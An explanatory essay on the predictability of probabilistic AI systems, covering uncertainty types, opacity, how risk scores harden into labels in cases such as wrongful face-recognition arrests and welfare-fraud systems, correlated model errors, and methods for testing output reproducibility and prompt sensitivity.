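# Predictability of algorithmic systems and managing the risks of probabilistic AI

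## What makes an AI system predictable or unpredictable

A probabilistic AI system outputs either an estimate that may be wrong or a random draw from several possible outputs. Banks use such systems to rate credit applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and the public uses them to answer questions and write text. A system is predictable to the extent that people can say in advance what it will do, or where it will succeed and fail. An error rate alone is no reason to reject a tool, since doctors and weather forecasters also make errors. Problems arise when nobody can tell which outputs are wrong and people act on all of them as fact.

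Older software is easier to predict because people wrote its rules. A payroll program multiplies hours by wages, and an auditor can check any payslip by hand. In machine learning, developers instead fit a mathematical function to many examples and then apply it to new cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stress that nobody can prove such a function correct because it is a hypothesis drawn from particular observations, and that its predictions are therefore uncertain too.

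### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

A model that screens card payments for fraud may score each payment with an estimated probability of fraud, such as 0.08. If the bank enters the same payment again tomorrow, the same model will return 0.08 again, because the computation involves no chance. The uncertainty is about whether the cardholder or a thief made the payment. If the model's estimates are accurate, about eight in a hundred payments with that score are fraudulent.

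A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes a probability at each step for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The system then randomly selects one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Canberra" 94% and "Sydney" 6%. Of a thousand people who enter those words, around sixty will read that the capital is Sydney, and normally none of them will see a percentage. The percentage measures how likely the word is to come next in the text, not how likely the statement is to be true, so a falsehood that many people have written down can rank high. Operators can set the system to always choose the most likely word, though small numerical differences in the computation may still change the result.

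### Random is not the same as unpredictable

Nobody can predict a single throw of a fair die, but in 6,000 throws the number of sixes will fall between about 943 and 1,057 about 95% of the time. That is regular enough for a casino to build a business on. Similarly, a company whose language model answers a certain question wrongly 6% of the time can expect about 60,000 errors in a million answers, though it cannot say which customers will get them. The model is harder to predict than the die because its odds are not known in advance, so the company has to estimate them by testing it.

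A system can also surprise the people who built it even if it always returns the same output for the same input. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which are set during training. Once those numbers are fixed, a network that only classifies its inputs is this kind of system. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs that EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, misclassified. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 87.63%. They also reproduce a scathing film review that a text classifier correctly marked as negative, but marked as positive after researchers changed "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie". Running such a model again on the same input would reproduce the mistake, which helps people study the mistake but not predict it.

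### What there is to foresee

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), published by the Alan Turing Institute, defines the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" It calls the possible lack of an answer the predictability problem. On this account, the problem applies to correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. An outcome is unpredictable if no one could foresee it at the time of deployment, even if it follows logically from the workings of the system.

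They give two reasons why developers cannot eliminate the problem through testing. First, so many steps go into designing, building and deploying a system that nobody can account for every source of error. Second, even a system free of errors may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseen. For example, a car told to take the shortest way home might follow that instruction correctly but take a winding road that makes its passenger sick.

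*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, January 2026) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable results such as performance and safety. People can anticipate these without predicting every detail of what a system does. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, but doesn't need to know every braking point and could not work them out, because they depend on other drivers and pedestrians. With text and images, too much foresight would defeat the purpose. A company that orders a marketing speech wants to be surprised by the wording and needs assurance only that the speech will follow the outline and not insult anyone.

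Their main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5%, averaged over roads that vary in how winding they are and weather that varies in how foggy it is. Read as a success rate, that means 37 or 38 failures in every hundred journeys, whichever system is at the wheel. The failures fall in different places:

- The results of A depend on how winding the road is, so a simple formula with that one input forecasts them quite well. Fog does the same for B.
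- For C and D a forecaster needs both inputs, and then does quite well.
- For E and F no simple formula in the two inputs works. There may be a complicated pattern, or none.

The six products differ greatly in use, since the owner of A can look at a map and decide to take the train. A test report that gave only the average would make them look interchangeable.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system. They also make the stronger claim that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. The car example does not establish this, because it holds average performance fixed. A seventh car that failed on 5% of journeys, entirely at random, would be a better choice than car A if failure meant a late parcel, but car A would be better if failure meant a crash, provided that its owner kept to the roads it can handle.

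Predictability also differs from quality. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, a language model sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. A router that always picks the right department and one that always picks a wrong one are equally predictable, because a forecaster knows beforehand whether each complaint will be routed correctly. A router that picks at random is right one time in five, and a forecaster cannot tell which complaints it will get right. Zhou and colleagues put this router's predictability at 0.20. That is hard to reconcile with their definition of predictability as the probability of correctly anticipating whether the system will be right, since a forecaster who always predicted "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time. Those forecasts still would not identify the complaints that had reached the right department.

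A system's predictability depends partly on who is forecasting and what information they have. An engineer with records of ten thousand trips might find the pattern in E that a passenger with a weather report would miss. Rane (2026) builds on this difference in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a draft legal article. She argues that people read one another fairly well because they share a biology, many experiences and often a culture, but are misled when they read human-sounding machines the same way. Rane concludes that the law should not expect ordinary users to foresee harmful behaviour by an AI system. In her view, the makers could foresee much of it with time and diligence, but currently have little incentive to try.

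### Foreseeing a failure and explaining it

When a delivery robot loses a parcel, an investigation may establish why, but Zhou and colleagues think it matters more whether anyone could have anticipated the loss before the robot set out. People can sometimes explain a failure they could not have predicted, or predict one they cannot explain. An engineer may fully explain a crash that nobody had any way of expecting. A fleet manager may know from the logs that a certain car fails in fog without knowing why, which is enough to keep the car in the garage. Rane thinks it unlikely that even the makers of a self-driving system could say exactly what caused it to hit a pedestrian, yet she thinks they can foresee such dangers.

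Explainable AI, a large research field, mostly looks for what led to a particular output. Zhou and colleagues propose a separate forecaster, called an assessor, that learns from past cases and their results where a system tends to succeed, and can give its forecast before the system runs. They also warn that language models' explanations may only imitate those a person would give.

*The limits of predicting agents from behaviour* applies results from the theory of causation to systems used in conditions that differ from those of their training. Observations from an undisturbed environment are not enough to determine what a system will do once somebody intervenes in that environment, though they can sometimes put bounds on it. The fleet manager's logs are therefore good evidence about next week on the same streets, but much weaker evidence about a new city.

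### Opacity, and who is kept in the dark

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how it reached its output. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Opacity has three common causes, and each leaves different people uninformed.

One reason an AI system can be opaque is secrecy. A bank refuses a credit card application and tells the applicant only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons. Müller calls this shallow opacity and regards it as a matter of power, since somebody chose to keep the applicant uninformed. The bank may be in a similar position if it only uses the system (the deployer) and the body that developed it or put it on the market (the provider) keeps its workings confidential.

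Disclosure does little for people who cannot understand what is disclosed. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use Jenna Burrell's term for this, "technical illiteracy". A specialist could follow the documents, but most customers and probably most managers could not.

Complexity also makes these systems hard for specialists to understand. Wood and Rebera point to the number of connections in a large network, and to developers who retrain their models within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. They call this opacity in practice. They argue that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are also opaque in principle, meaning that no human could understand core parts of them, because training sets part of the program without a person necessarily overseeing it. That shows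 that nobody wrote the rules down, but it does not really settle the harder question of whether anyone could ever work them out.

Müller adds a category, deep opacity, for cases that no expert effort could clear up. In his privacy examples, nobody can say what a supposedly anonymous dataset will reveal, because that depends on methods not yet invented and on other datasets that somebody may combine with it.

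Opaque systems are harder to predict, but prediction is still possible. The assessors that Zhou and colleagues propose, for example, need only a record of a system's results, not access to its inner workings. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using an opaque system to spot threats, which flags an unarmed man. The staff could not have predicted the error because they do not know what triggers such errors, but a person checks the video and nothing worse happens. In a weapon that fires without human approval, the same error could kill him. Even full access to a system does not guarantee predictability, since reading a three-line program that simulates a coin toss does not help to predict the result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and in the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to other questions about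 what programs do. These proofs concern methods that must work for all possible programs, so they do not prevent good forecasts about a particular one.

### Chance, ignorance and risk

Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced by learning more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be split evenly between the two answers in both cases, but can look up the word and find that it means head, while no study will improve the forecast of the coin.

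Let *x* be the description of a case, *y* its outcome, and *p*(*y* | *x*) the probability of each outcome given that description. Chance is the uncertainty that remains when one knows *p*(*y* | *x*) exactly. Ignorance concerns the gap between that true distribution and the one the model computes. According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, this gap can arise because the developers chose a type of function that cannot match the true distribution, or because they had too few or too poor examples to find the best function of that type.

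A single score does not show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. In a borrowed example, a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from limited data. The distinction matters little to someone who must decide immediately from the number alone. It matters a lot to someone who can wait, consult a colleague or collect more data, because those steps reduce ignorance but not chance.

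Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what is recorded about each case. Somebody who recorded only the fog on each journey would attribute car A's failures to chance. If they also recorded how winding the road was, they could explain most of that apparent randomness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping groups of data points that separate cleanly once a second measurement is available.

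The division between chance and ignorance is even more awkward for language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes uncertainty to chance when a phrase is ambiguous or several answers are equally valid, and to ignorance when a model trained mainly on English has to handle a language with little training text. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, cites recent work that doubts the two can be cleanly separated in large models, where they often interact. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division too crude for language models but useful as a foundation. It is probably best to use the division to ask whether more information would help with a doubtful output, and to be wary of any tool that claims to report the exact share of each.

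Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. When the harm can be priced, multiplying the two gives an average loss. For example, a 1% chance of losing €100 comes to €1 per case, while a 0.01% chance of losing €1 million comes to €100, so the rarer error is on average a hundred times as expensive. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues instead plot likelihood against severity in a grid, and also assess how solid the knowledge behind each estimate is. That knowledge is weaker for an unpredictable system, because the likelihood of harm is partly a guess.

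In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Blanchard and colleagues reply that such a ban would be hard to apply because predictability is a matter of degree, and real systems are neither fully predictable nor fully unpredictable. They want a shared framework that would help identify which systems are predictable enough to meet legal and ethical standards. They would also accept, under certain conditions, a highly unpredictable system whose actual impact is negligible. Taddeo and colleagues similarly argue that the greater the impact of the decisions a system supports, the less risk its users should accept. They suggest adapting the British safety principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

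## How a probability becomes a fixed outcome

An estimate of risk often fails to reach the person who has to act on it. A model may give a benefit claim a 70% chance of being fraudulent, while the clerk who stops the payment sees only the word "fraud". The uncertainty usually disappears over several small steps, most of which look reasonable to the people who take them. In Salon, University of Virginia researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson describe how, in policing, the question shifts from how certain a prediction is to what to do about it once a system signals a possible threat.

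*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should study the whole path from prediction to decision to outcome. A model can predict well and still leave people no better off, depending on what an organisation does with its output.

### From a score to a label

Suppose a benefits office scores claims by their estimated probability of fraud and flags every claim at 0.80 or above. It flags a claim at 0.81 but not one at 0.79, although their estimated probabilities are almost the same. A claim at 0.99 gets the same flag as the one at 0.81. If the scores match actual frequencies, 19 in 100 claims scored at 0.81 are honest, compared with 1 in 100 scored at 0.99. A caseworker who sees only the flag cannot tell which score a claim received.

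An office that cannot investigate everybody needs a cut-off. It loses information unnecessarily when its software then stores the flag and discards the score, or when staff pass on the flag alone. Lungu and Johnson add that vendors or agencies often quietly set the cut-offs used in policing, so the public seldom sees or debates the choice.

People who do see the number can also misread it. Face-recognition software compares two images and returns a similarity score, which measures how alike the faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a brief in which two civil-liberties groups argued this point. The brief concerns Jason Killinger, whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested after a casino's system matched him to a man the casino had banned. A former guard at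 the casino swore that a match scored at 99.7% or higher had proved false when someone checked it. He estimated that close to half of all alerts were false, while the casino's security director put the figure at around 10%. At either rate, a guard who treated every alert as a certain identification would regularly have stopped the wrong person.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman with stolen identities and forged documents withdrew money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through face-recognition software. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the program returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away.

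West Fargo police gave the lead to Fargo detectives at their request. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that the detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance photographs. He pointed out that the face on a forged ID may not be the face of the person carrying it.

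If the forger used Lipps's picture, the software may have matched it correctly, although press reports mostly call this a false match. Public accounts do not establish whose picture was used. Either way, the detectives took evidence about whose face was on the card as evidence about who had stood at the counter, and a more accurate program would not have corrected that mistake.

Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She spent nearly six months in custody, first in Tennessee and then in North Dakota, until her lawyer produced bank records that supported her account that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. Gulf News notes that part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all of it.

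West Fargo police had the same lead but told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anybody over the fraud in their own city. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Lipps's lawsuit claims that a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect and declined to issue a warrant. If so, police could choose how to act on the software's output, and the two departments made different choices.

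Lipps sued the city and its detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint alleges that Heck sought the warrant without corroborating the match. The defendants deny that he presented her as positively identified or stopped investigating once he had the result. They acknowledge that Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that by December the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

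Fargo has since adopted interim rules, listed in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Only criminal investigators may use the technology, a unit commander must approve each use and track each submission, and only state or federal bodies may run the search. These rules remove one handover. But none of the listed rules requires a result to come with a note of which image was searched, which the detectives needed to know.

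The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches, including those of Killinger and Lipps. These cases show that the error recurs, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because the count leaves out searches that led to the right person or to nobody.

### Taki Allen

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside after football practice with an empty crisp packet in his pocket. Omnilert, a program the school district uses to search camera images for guns, flagged him. A spokesman for the vendor told The Baltimore Banner that the company's staff had looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it to the district.

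Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff and a colleague from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. At 7:23 the first officer arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and found the packet.

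In this case people promptly checked the output and reached the right answer, but armed police came anyway. The state's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the video link and enlarged the image but did not notice the separate text message that cancelled the alert. According to the Baltimore Banner's report on the inspector general's findings, the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Seeing that figure on the screen would have given the principal a strong reason to wait for the review.

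The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while the vendor attributed it to the lighting and colouring of the packet. In Charles County, which uses the same product, only the security team receives alerts, so a principal there cannot act on one that the team has already cancelled.

### Labels that pass between agencies

Handovers multiply when many bodies share data. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through a scenario in which AI agents, programs that act with some independence, process welfare claims for many public bodies. The three researchers, at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, know of no such agents at work in welfare today and do not claim that the risks they describe are inevitable.

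In the scenario, one body's agent rates an applicant "high risk", partly from neutral-looking data such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. The employment service and the tax authority receive the label without the data or model behind it, or any indication of how error-prone the model is, and record it as a fact, like an age or an address. Their own agents learned from similar data and tend to reach the same conclusion. Each body therefore takes the others' agreement as confirmation, and the applicant cannot find out where the judgment came from.

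Darius and colleagues draw on SyRI, a former Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud whose risk reports could go to other agencies. SyRI makes the first handover plausible but is not evidence for the later stages, which they extrapolate from laboratory research on how groups of agents come to share rules of behaviour.

False confirmation can make an official too confident, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are cheating, and that a model flags 90% of the cheaters and 10% of the honest applicants. It flags 90 people from each group, so a flagged applicant has a 50% chance of being a cheater. If a second agency's flag just repeats the first, the chance is still 50%. An official who treats the two flags as independent findings will expect 81 cheaters and 9 honest applicants among those flagged twice, and conclude that the chance is 90%.

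### Little for anyone to check

Labels become fixed faster when neither staff nor the person affected can examine them. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to determine fraud, in many cases with no human review. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of how it worked. When a claimant's records disagreed with an employer's, the software sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the agency treated the claim as fraudulent. It then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the sum, and could take wages and tax refunds to recover it.

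The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and concluded that about 93% were wrong.

MiDAS relied largely on rules about mismatched records, so there was no learned score to keep. The uncertainty lay in inferring intent to deceive from a mismatch, which is weak evidence because it may come from an employer's typing error or a confusing form. A lack of response from an abandoned account is even weaker evidence. Officials could have explained the rules to the people they accused, so this is what Müller calls shallow opacity.

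In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the tax authority used a learned model from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that reviewers weren't told why an application had scored high. A reviewer in that position knows only that something may be wrong and goes looking for it. At that time, even a minor fault, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, was enough for the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefit. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of whom were left with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

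The model was only part of this. A parliamentary committee, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), also blamed ministers, officials, legislators and the administrative courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of entire childcare agencies, with no score involved. The model helped determine who would face an extremely harsh rule, and the rule would have been just as harsh if the model had been accurate.

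### Ten lenders and one model

If one lender wrongly refuses someone, that person can usually apply to another, which limits the damage from any single error. This safeguard only works if the lenders make different errors.

Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model with the same data and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 5. The table adds two arrangements between these.

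| How the ten lenders' errors relate | Good applicants rejected by all ten, per million |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.1 |
| Five lenders share one model, the other five are independent | 64 |
| Every model misreads the same 5% of applicants, and errors are otherwise independent | About 50,000 |
| All ten share one model | 200,000 |

Every lender in the table has an error rate of 20%, and a good applicant receives two wrongful rejections on average. An auditor who examined only one lender would find the same error rate in all four arrangements. To see the difference, the auditor would have to follow applicants from lender to lender.

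It is unrealistic to expect lenders' decisions to be fully independent even without AI, since human loan officers read the same credit files. A shared model may also be more accurate. If it cut the error rate from 20% to 10%, good applicants would receive nine offers on average instead of eight, but one in ten would still receive none.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in commercial services that classify text, images and speech (*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, 2023). Across 11 datasets, they compared several companies' predictions for the same items and counted the items that every service got wrong. There were more of these than independent errors would produce. When a service improved, it mostly corrected errors on items that a competitor already classified correctly, and rarely on items that every service had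 got wrong. Most of the items were things like recorded words and photographs, so the study shows that services tend to fail on the same items but does not measure how many borrowers or jobseekers a market shuts out.

Buying from a different vendor offers less protection than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors across companies. If that continues, better models will wrongly reject fewer people, but those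 people will gain less by applying elsewhere.

### Predictions that help to bring about what they predict

A prediction can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. After a cardiac arrest, doctors estimate whether an unconscious patient will recover, and may withdraw life support if they expect severe brain damage. The patient then dies, and the estimate appears to have been correct.

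In *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis with mortality after cardiac arrest*, Elmer and colleagues (2016) used data on several thousand North American patients to compare those whose doctors withdrew treatment within 72 hours with similar patients who continued to receive it. They estimated that, with continued treatment, 26% of the first group would have survived to leave hospital and 16% would have done so with good function. Doctors made the predictions in this study, and the comparison relies on statistical adjustment because nobody could assign such patients at random. The estimate still gives an idea of how many wrong predictions a seemingly perfect record may contain. If a model had marked 100 such patients as certain to die and doctors had withdrawn treatment from all of them, all 100 predictions would have appeared correct,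 even though perhaps 26 of the deaths were avoidable.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem mathematically. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome who would have benefited from it, those patients do worse after the hospital introduces the model. The model still separates good from bad outcomes at least as well as before, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would consider it a success. The paper also shows that, in the setting it studies, a model whose probabilities match actual frequencies both before and after its introduction has not changed the outcomes, so stable calibration is not evidence of benefit.

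In policing, predictions affect recorded crime more than crime itself, because officers record offences where they patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into a published predictive-policing algorithm. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, according to estimates based on a national health survey, but the algorithm directed patrols mainly to poorer and non-white districts where police had already made many drug arrests. When they simulated police discovering 20% more crime in the targeted places, the algorithm rated further crime there as even more likely.

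*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models a simplified city with two districts, where police assign patrols according to recorded crime and only patrols record it. The paper proves that a district with slightly more crime ends up with practically all of the patrols. Crime reports from residents weaken this loop, and it can be corrected by giving less weight to incidents found in places that officers were very likely to visit anyway.

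Both of these are simulations or proofs, and the results of a field trial are less alarming. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a Los Angeles experiment that randomly varied whether officers patrolled places chosen by an algorithm or by human analysts. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. But the analysts worked from much the same police records as the algorithm, so the trial cannot rule out a feedback loop that affects both.

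This happens only when people act on predictions, and sometimes they do not. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended programmes for jobseekers. They also cite a widely used hospital model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff who receive that many alerts may stop reading them. People can give an output too little weight as well as too much, and showing them its error rate would help with both problems.

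### False certainty without a probabilistic model

Lungu and Johnson trace the cases of Lipps and Allen to a single cause, which is that people treat the probabilities AI systems produce as certainties. This does not explain two of the worst official failures involving software, because the software in those cases did not produce probabilities.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two disagreed and the recipient did not supply payslips, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the recipient's income in every fortnight. A casual worker might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits. The calculation would give her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she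 truthfully reported none, and would produce the same debt each time it was run on the same inputs.

The Federal Court found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The British Post Office relied on accounting software called Horizon. In 2015, a screen froze at Dalmellington in Scotland while a sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Horizon recorded the delivery four times and showed a shortfall of £24,000. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to cover such shortfalls, and between 1999 and 2015 more than 900 were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data. The High Court held in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019) that Horizon had contained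 numerous bugs that could create false shortfalls. Sub-postmasters could not see the underlying records that might have exposed the bugs.

Both systems did involve uncertainty, since an average may not fit a person's earnings and any large program may have bugs, but no official had ever estimated it, so there was no estimate to lose. They resemble Michigan because in all three cases an institution asserted what its computer had produced and left individuals to disprove it, usually without the records they needed. Replacing a scoring model with fixed rules would not prevent that. It might make matters worse, because a score at least lets people see that it could be wrong, whereas a debt of A$1,204.50 looks like the result of a measurement.

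Developers can measure a scoring model's error rate in advance, and staff can pass it along, so preserving that information depends largely on the system's design. With a rule-based system, someone has to find the untested assumption or the bug before anyone can report the error it causes.

### Questions for tracing a system

The simplest way to apply this to a system in use is to take one real case that ended badly and work backwards from the outcome to the first output, with these questions:

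- What does the output actually measure, and what do the people who act on it believe that it measures? In Fargo the two differed.
- At what point does a number become a label, and can people after that point still look up the number?
- Who receives the label, and does a correction reach all of them in the same place as the original?
- When two offices or two systems agree, did they examine different evidence?
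- What would a reviewer need to see in order to disagree, and does the reviewer see it?
- What happens to a person who does not reply, and how does anyone know that the message arrived?
- Which other organisations use the same model or the same data, and does a person rejected here have a realistic chance there?
- Does acting on the prediction change the records that will later serve to check it?
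- If the system follows fixed rules, which of them replaces a missing fact with an assumption, and how often has anybody tested that assumption against real cases?

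## Measuring how far a system's behaviour can be foreseen

An organisation can measure how predictable a system is before relying on it. It needs more than one measure, because a system may be consistent in one respect and erratic in another. For example, a fraud model may always return the same score for the same payment, but return a very different score when a clerk writes the date in another format. The first tests below require only access to the system. The later ones need the training data, a record of past results or a very large number of trials.

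### Repeating the same input

The simplest test is to enter the same input many times and count the different outputs. An ordinary scoring model should produce only one. A language model's count depends on a setting called temperature, *T*. The model computes a number *z* for each word (or word fragment) that could come next, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

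Suppose that "Canberra" has a probability of 94% and "Sydney" 6% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 the split becomes about 80 to 20, and at 0.5 it becomes 99.6 to 0.4. At 0 the text often still varies between runs, even though the software always takes the most probable word.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model does billions of such additions, and when two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide which ranks higher.

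Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changing order of additions to variation in the batch, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is, though no other user's text leaks into it. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish at unpredictable moments, but the AI company's researchers point out that a graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times returns exactly the same result each time.

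They then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments). At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After they replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

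Two outputs can state a person's birthplace differently and both be correct, so counting distinct texts exaggerates the variation for somebody who only wants the fact. A company that tests a model for approving refunds should count how often the decision changes and ignore changes in wording. But small differences matter when a later step builds on them, as happens in text generation, where each word depends on the words before it.

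Making a model give identical output each time slows it down. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of its fix for varying output, about 61.5% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers on SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a single request that needs reproducible output forces its whole batch through the slower routines and reduces the server's throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking it and redoing the parts that differ, only for the requests that need reproducible output. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant shape so that the fast routines give repeatable results.

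These fixes can also fail if another part of the server behaves differently from run to run. *Vosti* (2026) notes that the scheduler and the memory that stores earlier parts of a conversation must be consistent too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that setting a fixed "seed", the starting number for the random draws, controls the randomness of sampling but leaves the numerical differences in place. A buyer whose provider promises "deterministic" output should therefore ask exactly what the provider has fixed.

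*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making output reproducible. In testing, reproducible output can hide risks, because if a model would give a dangerous answer in 5% of random draws, a tester who sees only its most likely answer may never find out. Testers should use the settings that real users will have. Even then, 20 repetitions would miss a 5% answer about a third of the time, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Perfectly reproducible output can also be wrong, since a system can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

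### Changing what should not matter

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) use the term "invariance test" for a test that changes the input in a way that should not change the answer. For example, researchers changed "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie". A tester might also reorder the options in a question, replace one name with another or present the same facts in a different order, and then count how many decisions change.

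Language models have been highly sensitive to small changes in prompt formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied details such as spacing, capital letters and separators in prompts that contained a few worked examples. For one model, LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on a task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and models with more training in following instructions were still sensitive.

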